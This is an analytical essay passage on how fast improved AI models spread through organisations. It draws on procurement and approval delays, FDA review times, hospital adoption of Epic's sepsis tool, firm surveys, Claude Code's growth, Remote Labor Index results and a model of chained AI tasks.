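| E | 6 | 13 | 19 | 6 |

All five hospitals were installing the same software, so its quality doesn't explain why the time taken ranged from 5 to 13 months. The amount of paperwork doesn't explain it either, since the hospital with the most forms finished first. Each hospital had one person handling data protection, often with nobody to cover holidays or sickness. Hospital D, the only one whose lead clinician had introduced AI before, spent a year corresponding about whether the project counted as patient care or research, then raised new questions about liability and procurement, and pulled out.

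The hospitals that got sign-off faster took longer to install the software, and total times were within three months of each other. Four hospitals are too few to rule out chance. But if the timing depended mainly on outside IT suppliers, faster sign-off would have saved little time.

*The role of procurement frameworks in responsible AI innovation* reports a suggestion that national purchasing schemes hold each supplier's data-protection documents, so that hospitals don't each have to start again. That would probably help, though Oxford's shared paperwork didn't prevent these delays.

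### From over a year to five weeks

Waits have shortened most clearly at the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which checks the security of cloud services for US government agencies. In mid-2024 an authorisation took more than a year on average. By August 2025 it took about five weeks, according to the General Services Administration (GSA, 2025), which runs the programme. FedScoop reports that FedRAMP authorised 49 services in fiscal year 2024 and 114 in the first ten months of fiscal 2025.

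GSA credits the improvement to a redesign called FedRAMP 20x, which cuts documentation and automates checks. It also matches the checks to the risk, so a public website needn't meet requirements meant for the most sensitive systems (FedTech, 2026). But only four services had come through 20x by then. The others took the older route, which was also receiving record numbers of applications (FedRAMP, 2025). Most of the improvement must therefore have come from getting through the old queue faster.

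The average wait in a steady queue is the number of applications waiting divided by the rate at which they are finished. At 49 authorisations a year, a one-year wait implies about 49 applications in the queue. At the 2025 rate of roughly 2.7 a week, a five-week wait implies about 14.

A single-step release could create a backlog at FedRAMP, as it could with reports of software flaws. If a much better model led software companies to submit 100 extra products in one month, FedRAMP would need about 37 weeks to clear them at its 2025 rate. GSA (2025) has since given AI services priority, which shortens their wait but makes other products wait longer. This doesn't help if the backlog is made up of AI services.

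The five-week figure is GSA's own. Under the older route, a supplier first had to find an agency to sponsor it, which was often slow and expensive. Once a service is authorised, an agency still has to buy it and decide what to use it for.

### Medical clearance is a small part of the wait

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) takes its figure of an extra three to five years for healthcare AI from a 2022 Brookings article, so the estimate describes the specialised diagnostic software of that time better than today's general-purpose models. The report adds that experts disagree about whether such gaps will narrow.

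Regulatory review accounts for a small part of the delay. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a median of 162 days to clear a device that uses machine learning, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. That is a little over five months out of at least 36. The figure excludes the time a company spends preparing its application, but much of the remaining delay must come from steps within hospitals, like those in the NHS.

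There is no sign that clearance got faster as AI improved. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* found a median of 134 days between 1995 and 2024 for the route that nearly all AI devices take, compared with 151 days for that route in 2024 alone. (The two studies counted devices separately, so the small rise may mean nothing.)

By December 2025 the FDA had cleared 1,357 AI devices, but companies or researchers had tested only three of them on patient outcomes, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. A careful hospital therefore has good reason to run its own tests even after clearance. But Stanford Medicine (2025) points out that products can change faster than anyone can run a full trial. The tested version may therefore have been replaced by the time the results arrive.

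### Epic's sepsis tool

Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of risk prediction, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and concluded that risk prediction still relies on old, simple models, mainly regression. They think safety is a major reason, because complex models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal.

Their main example is a tool from Epic, a company that sells software for electronic patient records. The tool predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so the tool was partly predicting what the doctor already suspected.

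This example doesn't support the argument very well. The first version of the tool, from 2018, was a regression, so it belongs with the simple models that cautious institutions supposedly prefer. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it, so any safety limit on the speed of adoption did not stop them. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients.

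The uptake of Epic's second version, released in November 2022, is much better evidence for slow diffusion. This version used a more modern method and fixed some of the first version's faults. Wong and colleagues compared the two on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, using a standard score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The new version scored higher at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Yet in August 2025, nearly three years after its release, 95 organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the old one.

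These hospitals were already Epic customers, so they didn't need a new supplier to get the better model. Wong and colleagues don't say why so many kept the old one, but their results suggest a reason. All four health systems tuned the new version on their own past records before using it. The score at which it caught 60% of cases also ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so one hospital can't safely copy another's alarm setting. Even with the alarm properly set, only 13–26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. A hospital might reasonably decide that the gain wasn't worth the work.

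A much larger improvement would change that calculation, but it would remove the work only if the new model performed equally well everywhere without tuning. A hospital would still want to check that before trusting the model.

### What firms say is stopping them

Hospitals are an extreme case, so it is worth asking whether ordinary firms report the same obstacles. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asked firms with at least ten employees that had considered AI but weren't using it for their reasons. They could give more than one. BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* and AI World report the 2025 answers:

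| Reason for not using AI | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 70% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 54% |
| Data protection and privacy | 53% |
| Cost | 38% |
| AI is not useful to the firm | 18% |

Few of these firms were waiting for AI to become useful. A more capable model might require less expertise and do enough to justify its cost, but it wouldn't clarify the law or give a firm the right to share its customers' data. However, the survey question leaves out firms that never considered AI, and many of those may see no use for it. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a study of euro-area firms, which found that smaller firms were more likely to call AI irrelevant to their business. Lack of skills was the top obstacle there too, followed by privacy, ethics and compatibility with existing systems.

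These surveys can't show whether the obstacles shrank as models improved. The share of EU firms using AI rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, according to Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), which suggests that some obstacles were becoming easier to overcome. But even a survey repeated every year would be hard to interpret, because firms leave the group of non-users when they adopt AI. If 50 of 100 non-users worry about privacy and 30 of the others start using AI, the share of non-users with privacy worries rises from 50% to 71%, although no firm has become more worried. To measure the obstacles properly, researchers would have to ask the same firms the same questions every year, even after they adopt AI.

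Privacy worries also limit how much AI companies and their customers learn from each other. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, and that firms may be unwilling or not allowed to share sensitive records with an AI company. Each sector, and sometimes each organisation, then has to go through its own trial and error to make AI useful.

### A new model under an old approval

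An organisation that has already been through these waits can avoid most of them when a new model is released. If a bank has a contract with a cloud provider, and its security team has approved the service, the provider may be able to add the model without a new purchase. The bank would then only have to decide whether to switch it on.

The US military is trying to make this its normal practice. In January 2026 a memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, ordered officials to arrange for the latest models to reach staff within 30 days of public release. Ability to meet that deadline is to be a main criterion in choosing suppliers. Other parts of the memorandum deal with the rest of the purchase:

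- One part of the department is to accept another's security approval instead of repeating it.
- Anyone who refuses the department's AI office access to data must justify the refusal within seven days.
- A board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't set by law.

If this works, it would shorten the wait regardless of how good the model is. It is only a target, though, and a June memorandum suggests that officials had not yet met it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence and intelligence agencies another 120 days to revise their purchasing, to close the gap between the models the public could use and those available to national security staff.

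The June memorandum could also slow adoption. It requires agencies to ensure that no supplier can materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The aim is to stop a company from disabling or weakening a system during an operation. But replacing a model with a far better one is surely a material change too, so an agency may not get the upgrade overnight, as an ordinary chatbot subscriber does.

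An existing approval also covers only the terms the organisation agreed to, as Microsoft's staff found when Fable 5 came with new rules on storing data. The January memorandum creates a similar risk for suppliers because it requires new AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". A company that insisted on its own restrictions could have its model excluded, however capable the model was.

### Use without approval

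Workers can also avoid the delay by using AI without asking for permission. To show that doctors and lawyers don't wait for their institutions, the AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

Both figures look too high for the argument that relies on them. In the American Medical Association's survey, about 12% of doctors in 2024 had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The questions differ, and "clinical decisions" could include looking up a dose. But the AI Futures Project's own example is a doctor who types in a treatment plan and asks for problems, which is much closer to a second opinion. The project also supports the 76% figure by citing a team member, a doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area, who finds it about right, but the Bay Area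 is not a typical place.

A rise of 60 percentage points in a year is also much larger than other records show. Use of generative AI at work among all American workers rose by 10 points in the year to November 2025. Lawyers work with text all day and may well have moved faster, but a jump that large suggests that the two surveys may have sampled different kinds of people or used different questions.

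As the AI Futures Project reports them, the two figures don't separate people who broke a rule from people whose employer allowed AI or had no policy, so they don't measure how much unapproved use there is. There is certainly some, since lawyers have had to apologise in court for citing cases that a chatbot invented.

A doctor who opens a chatbot skips the tender and the data-protection forms. The doctor usually skips the regulator too, since the FDA's authority doesn't extend to many tools that support clinical decisions, as Stanford Medicine notes. After a single-step release, the doctor could have the new model the same day, while the hospital's official system might be a year and a half away. A bigger jump would tempt more staff to use the model without permission. Their employers might then approve it faster, to bring its use under control, or ban it.

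### When a bigger jump means a longer review

The length of some reviews depends on the model, contrary to the assumption so far, because reviewers take longer over things they haven't seen before.

FDA records give a rough measure of how much longer review takes when a device is novel. Most AI devices go through a route called 510(k), in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A novel device of low or moderate risk has no such equivalent, so it takes the De Novo route instead. In 2024 the median review time was 151 days for 510(k) and 372 days for De Novo. Devices on the two routes also differ in other ways, so novelty may not explain the whole gap.

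Withholding versions could push a product from the shorter review route to the longer one, because each released version might have served as the comparison for the next. But one large release needs only one review. In a hypothetical schedule, a company finishes versions in months 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the regulator reviews one at a time, always starting on the newest. A review takes 5 months if the version resembles something already approved and 12 if it doesn't. The first version resembles an existing product.

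| Release policy | Final version approved | Approved before then |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Month 15 | Version 1 from month 5, version 2 from month 10 |
| Single-step, treated as similar | Month 14 | Nothing |
| Single-step, treated as novel | Month 21 | Nothing |

A single-step release gains one month in the best case and loses six months in the worst. In either case, patients go without the earlier versions.

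Security reviews can also take longer for a model several generations ahead of anything on sale, because reviewers would have more to examine and no recent release to compare it with. The same would apply to government reviews. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that the US administration issued an executive order in June 2026 on voluntary reviews of the most advanced models. The government can also block access after a customer's own reviews are finished, as its ban on Fable 5 did to customers who had already passed every internal check.

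## Reports from firms on products built early and on the cost of integration

After an organisation gets permission to use a model, someone has to fit the model into the organisation's work. Product makers can do some of this before the model exists, and buyers do the rest after release. The evidence on both comes mostly from companies describing their own successes, often to people who sell AI, so it deserves more scepticism than official records.

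### Building for the next model

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, says in an interview transcribed by Versolexis that Anthropic's policy is to "build for the model six months from now". He advises founders to look for work that models do badly today, because he expects models to get good at it. A product built this way is weak until the model improves. According to *Boris Cherny on Claude Code*, the tool suited few users in its first months because the model wasn't yet capable enough.

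Ramp, which sells corporate cards and finance software, takes a similar approach to the AI agents its staff use. In Anthropic's *Office Hours*, Ramp's chief technology officer, Rahul Sengottuvelu, says the company builds for what will be possible in three to six months, since something designed for today's model may be out of date when it ships. Ramp's engineers used to write a lot of scaffolding, the extra code that makes up for a model's weaknesses, and kept having to remove it when a new model no longer needed it. They now try to give the model more tools and information and wait for it to improve. But Sengottuvelu concedes that the product also has to work today, or there won't be a business. (Most of the agents in the interview do software engineering, so Ramp is only partly an example from outside coding.)

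The founders of the code editor Cursor said on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024 that they got early access to GPT-4 in late 2022 and that the improvement felt enormous. They therefore didn't have to rely on a forecast alone, because they were building for a model that already existed but wasn't yet available to the public.

### When the better model arrived

Claude Code has the best-documented growth of the three:

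| Date | What had happened |
|---|---|
| Late 2024 | The prototype wrote 10–20% of Cherny's code |
| February 2025 | Anthropic released it to the public |
| September 2025 | Annualised revenue was over $500 million |
| November 2025 | Annualised revenue reached $1 billion |
| February 2026 | Annualised revenue was over $2.5 billion |
| June 2026 | Cherny had written no code by hand for about eight months |

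The revenue figures come from Anthropic's own announcements. The others come from the software company WorkOS, Station F's *I have not written a single line of code since November* and Lichtenberg's *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’* (2026). SemiAnalysis, quoted in the newsletter Product Tapas, estimated that by February 2026 Claude Code was also making about 4% of the world's public commits (saved changes to code that anyone can see).

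Cherny credits the models, and in Station F's account each new one made the tool better and brought in more users. In May 2025 Anthropic released its Claude 4 models and fully launched Claude Code on the same day, and use grew more than tenfold in about three months. That fits the idea that a product built early gains users quickly when it gets a stronger model. But the full launch also ended the tool's preview stage, and around the same time Anthropic included it in subscribers' plans, so price and access changed along with capability.

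Cursor's annualised revenue passed $100 million around the start of 2025 and $1 billion that November. Cursor lets people choose between several companies' models, so no single release can explain its growth.

Cherny says in the Versolexis transcript that no part of Claude Code is more than six months old, because the team keeps trying things with users and rewriting them. So the product that benefited from Claude 4 was not one that Anthropic had finished earlier and held back. By the time the better model arrived, Anthropic had a team that knew its users and could rebuild the product around the model. A firm can prepare this way only if it already has a product on sale before the better model arrives.

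Claims about AI's effect on Anthropic's own work vary. Product Tapas reports that Cherny said productivity per engineer had grown 150%, a factor of 2.5, since Claude Code launched. Redwood Research estimated a factor of 1.4 for engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about that time. Cherny may be counting output, such as code changes, while Redwood was estimating how much faster useful work got done.

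### Products that came too early

Other companies also built products before models were good enough to support them, but without success. AutoGPT, an open-source program from March 2023, had GPT-4 set itself a series of tasks and carry them out without supervision. Within weeks it was one of the most popular projects on GitHub, but it often got stuck repeating the same steps, and few people found a lasting use for it. Its basic idea was right, but when models became good enough for long tasks, most users went to newer products such as Claude Code.

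Humane's AI Pin, a $699 assistant that people wore on their clothes, went on sale in April 2024. Reviewers found it slow and often wrong. In February 2025 Humane sold most of its assets to the computer maker HP for $116 million, and the pins lost nearly all their functions ten days later. That left Humane without a product that better models could improve. Better models would not have fixed everything, because the device also overheated and did little that a phone couldn't.

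A company that builds a product before models are good enough to run it has to fund the product until they are. Anthropic could afford to do this for months with a coding tool, which its own engineers were using every day. A start-up with one product and enough money for a year might have closed just before the model it needed came out.

These failures matter because people mostly interview founders who succeeded. Suppose 160 start-ups build for a future model and 8 succeed, while 40 build for the current model and 2 succeed. The success rate is 5% either way, so building ahead made no difference. Yet 8 of the 10 successful founders would recommend it, and an interviewer who spoke only to them might conclude that it caused their success. Nobody seems to have counted how many companies built for a model that came too late or never came, so the founders' advice can't show that building ahead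 improves a company's chances.

### Building for a secret model

Cherny's method relies on seeing where current models are weak and how fast they are improving. Suppose an AI company improves its model every three months. If it releases every version, a start-up that builds six months ahead has to predict the result of two improvements, and can adjust its plans after seeing the first. If the AI company releases nothing for two years and then releases all the improvements at once, the start-up has to predict the result of eight improvements without seeing any of them.

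A firm can prepare in part for a better model without knowing what it will be like, because almost any such model will need access to the firm's data, limits on what it may do and a way to test its work. Engineers at Ramp, for example, have connected their main agent to the company's code, messages, error reports and support tickets. Staff tell the agent what they want done but not how, and the engineers try to keep features from depending on one model's quirks. Most of this work should still be useful when a stronger model comes out.

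Other guesses depend on facts that only the AI company knows, such as its model's speed. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Claude Fable 5.2 topped an index of AI capability in November 2026, but took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, and more than four minutes to start answering. A company that had correctly predicted the model's capability and built a live telephone assistant for it would still have found it too slow. O'Shei suggests using the model for overnight jobs instead, such as analysing legal documents.

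The AI company knows what its model can do before release, and so do any partners to whom it shows the model. For example, the training-data company Mercor tested Fable 5 before its launch, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). After a single-step release, the developer and a few chosen partners would therefore probably have the best-prepared products, and everyone else would start later than under gradual release.

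Even the developer would miss some uses. *Boris Cherny on Claude Code* describes people using the coding tool to analyse genomes, recover wedding photos and help grow tomatoes. A data scientist learned to open a terminal just to run database queries with it, and within a week the rest of the data science team was doing the same. Anthropic developed Cowork, its agent for work other than coding, after noticing such uses. A company can see some of them among its own staff, but it is likely to miss those in fields where it employs few people.

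Secrecy could save firms some wasted effort, because they would not write scaffolding for versions that never came out. But they would spend those two years adding scaffolding to the last public model, which would seem less temporary than usual, and they might then have more to dismantle when the new model arrived.

### Connecting software

After a model is released, buyers have to connect it to their existing systems, and the cost of doing so seems to be falling. Most of the work is writing connectors (code that passes data between programs) and moving old code to newer systems, and AI agents increasingly do both themselves.

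Mercor's APEX-SWE test includes building and connecting systems and finding faults in running software. Fable 5 completed 65.5% of its tasks, compared with 45.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, the largest jump Mercor had recorded between consecutive leading models. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the model had completed a 50-million-line code migration in a day, work that would have taken a team two months. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5's successor helped the company's engineers finish migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

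The seller chose these examples, and none gives the full cost of a migration, including testing the new system and switching over to it. Still, these tasks are the ones that make integration expensive, and the improvement is large. A firm that had put off replacing a 30-year-old database because rewriting the programs around it was too expensive might now be able to go ahead. In that respect, a bigger jump would speed up diffusion, whether or not the developer had withheld any versions.

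### Freelance projects with the brief attached

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest evidence that AI can take over whole jobs without much help. It uses 240 projects that professionals had completed, mostly for clients on freelance platforms. The projects include architectural drawings, animations, product designs and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

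| Date | Best AI system | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Better models account for only part of the rise to 15.8%, because the test set-up also changed. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newer tests gave each agent a computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent to criticise its work. The spending limit was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for other models. Fable 5 did much better than Opus 4.8, which scored 8.3% in the same round of tests with a broadly similar set-up but a third of the budget.

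The testers had done a good deal of integration themselves. They installed the software, gave the agent control of the computer and arranged for someone to check the results. A customer would have to do the same or buy a product that did.

Most of the thinking about what to do in these projects was also done beforehand. The professional who did the original work supplied the brief and the files, and Mazeika and colleagues made sure that these contained enough information to complete the project. They left out work that requires talking to the client or working on a team, such as tutoring and project management. They also left out back-end development, the programming of the systems behind a website or app, because it was hard to judge on their evaluation platform. Much of the work of integrating AI into a firm is of these excluded kinds.

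The index is therefore good evidence about one part of the economy, freelance work, where clients have already worked out how to describe a job to a stranger, send the files and judge the result. Replacing the freelancer with an AI system requires almost no reorganisation, so Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker may arrive there first, and a big jump in capability could spread through it within weeks.

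Ordinary employment seems to be harder for AI models than freelance work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried six models, including those two, on real tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. That standard may have been higher than a freelance client's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of missing instructions.

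### Engineers in the field

AI companies have acted as though customers need help integrating their models. OpenAI employs "forward deployed engineers", who work at customers' businesses. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes how some of them worked with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on a system that gives each farmer personalised advice on applying pesticide. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a sign that AI companies are becoming willing to do the hard work of easing adoption.

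AI companies' hiring of engineers to help customers with integration is weaker evidence than it seems that integration remains expensive. If the cost halved, more firms would attempt integration, and AI companies might hire more engineers to help them. These engineers may also work on the hardest cases while easier ones go ahead without them. Measuring whether integration is getting cheaper would require knowing how many engineer-hours a typical installation takes and how that number changes from one model to the next. AI companies must have records of this, and publishing them would be very useful.

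Firms also still report having to redesign their work. Microsoft says that most business leaders accept the need but don't know how to do it, because the processes they want to change keep the business running. Its own product teams stopped working on features for three weeks to attend a programme called Camp AIR, where they mapped their workflows from end to end and practised new ones with coaches. For a team of ten, that is 30 person-weeks of work before any benefit. Microsoft sells tools for this kind of change, so it has a reason to stress how much firms need, but it also spent its own teams' time on it.

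A stronger model can prompt a firm to redesign how it develops products. Two years ago, a product manager might have spent six months getting teams to agree on a detailed plan before anyone wrote code. A member of the Claude Code team told Willison that this order has since reversed, and that engineers now need a better sense of what is worth building. That is a large change in a short time, but the company makes the model, employs people who are keen to use it and can reorganise a product team without outside approval.

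Some of the old work remains even there. Cherny said Anthropic still hires developers because someone has to talk to customers, coordinate with other teams and decide what to build next (quoted in Willison, 2026). Aaron Levie, who runs the file-storage company Box, goes further and argues that the "last mile" of human labour will resist automation, according to Platformer. Neither is a neutral forecaster, because Box sells to the people doing that labour and Anthropic sells the automation.

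### Access and trust

Nothing in these reports suggests that better models make it easier to decide what an AI system should be allowed to do. Microsoft lists what a firm needs before agents can work at scale, including a way to identify who is asking, rules about what they may see, and a record of what each agent did and why. A capable model can write the software for all of this, but someone with authority still has to choose the rules and take responsibility for them.

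At Ramp, the security team set up the agents' network access and keys, and each agent gets only the access it needs. Ramp moved quickly partly because the security staff themselves used the agents, and more capable AI wouldn't give a slower firm that advantage.

AI output is becoming easier to trust in some kinds of work. At Anthropic, the bottleneck has moved from writing code to reviewing it, and several AI agents now review each change from different points of view. Cherny says in Fortune's *I haven't written a line of code in 8 months* (2026) that this catches nearly every bug. But code is unusually easy to check, because a computer can run it.

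In his first test of Fable at Ramp, Sengottuvelu had it write a large piece of code for the company's testing system and deliberately didn't read it. Ramp then ran the new code alongside the old for a few weeks to see whether it behaved correctly. The new code was consistently faster. Building confidence in it took longer than writing it, but people could do other work in the meantime.

Outside coding, AI is a poor judge of AI. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it so that its overall acceptance rate on older models matched that of human judges. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

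| Model | Work that people accepted | Work that the AI judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

One project asked for a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5's picture looked good, but it had come from an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model in the right program, which AI agents still did badly. As AI systems improve, their bad work may look more like good work and take longer to check. The human judges could also compare the work with a professional's version, which a client doesn't have.

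Connecting a model to a firm's systems gets easier as models improve, and so does checking its output where a computer can test the result. Nobody has shown that it also gets easier to grant models authority, redesign work or trust output that only an expert can judge. This doesn't prove that these tasks stay equally hard, because no one seems to have measured the effort they take in the same firms over several generations of models.

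### When several steps become one

A better AI model can make redesign worth paying for even if redesign never gets cheaper. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm whose work consists of steps in a fixed order. A person can do a step by hand or have AI do it and check the result. The firm can also have AI do several neighbouring steps, called a chain, with a person checking only the last one.

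A chain saves time because it needs only one check, but it fails if any step fails. If the AI succeeds at each step with probability *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, and one attempt at the chain takes a person *t* hours to set up and check, the expected time is

*t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × …)

If each of four steps has a 70% chance of success, the whole chain works 24% of the time, so a person needs about four attempts. At 95% per step, it works 81% of the time.

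Hand-offs also take time, because the first worker has to explain their work to the next. A chain that covers both workers' steps removes the hand-off.

In one of the paper's examples, a skilled worker does a short, difficult step and then hands over to a less skilled worker for a long, easy one. The quality of the AI, *α*, is its chance of succeeding at a task of standard difficulty. The easy step has that difficulty, while the hard one is as difficult as six such tasks in a row. The cheapest way to organise the work depends on *α*:

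| AI quality (*α*) | Cheapest arrangement | Cost per unit of output |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | No AI | 18 |
| 0.50 | AI helps with the easy step | 14.0 |
| 0.75 | AI helps with the easy step | 12.7 |
| 0.80 | AI does both steps in a chain | 9.5 |
| 0.90 | AI does both steps in a chain | 4.2 |

Raising the quality from 0.50 to 0.75 saves only 1.3 because the firm still needs the skilled worker and the hand-off, which together cost 10. Once quality passes about 0.77, the firm needs neither, and the next 0.15 of improvement saves 8.5. A firm could reasonably report for years that better models had changed little, and then see its costs fall by two-thirds within a couple of releases.

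This means sudden gains don't require a single-step release. Under gradual release, firms with easier work would cross their thresholds first and others would follow over several years. If a company withheld the intermediate versions, many firms would cross at the same time and all look for the same consultants and engineers to help them reorganise.

The model leaves out the one-off cost of reorganising. Suppose that moving to the chain costs the firm 100. At a quality of 0.80, the chain saves about 3 per unit of output compared with the old arrangement, so the firm recovers the cost after 34 units. At 0.90, it saves about 8 per unit, and the firm recovers the same cost after 13 units. Giving firms a much stronger reason to reorganise is the most convincing way a large jump could speed up the slow part of diffusion.

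Demirer and colleagues find some support for the model in data on American occupations. AI does more of the work when the steps it suits are next to each other than when they are scattered through the job, and people are more likely to use AI for a step if they use it for the neighbouring ones. However, a language model supplied the order of the steps. The data also cover AI use at only one point in time, so they don't show whether costs fall suddenly as AI improves.

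The paper also assumes that AI doesn't reduce the effort required for the remaining hand-offs. AI could draft the notes that one worker leaves for another, but Demirer and colleagues expect part of that effort to persist because it depends on unwritten knowledge and personal relationships.

A chain also requires the AI's intermediate work to go unchecked, so the firm can't use one if a regulator or a cautious manager insists that a person approve the difficult step before the easy one begins. At a quality of 0.90, the firm's cost would then be 12.2 instead of 4.2, and even a perfect AI would lower it only to 12.
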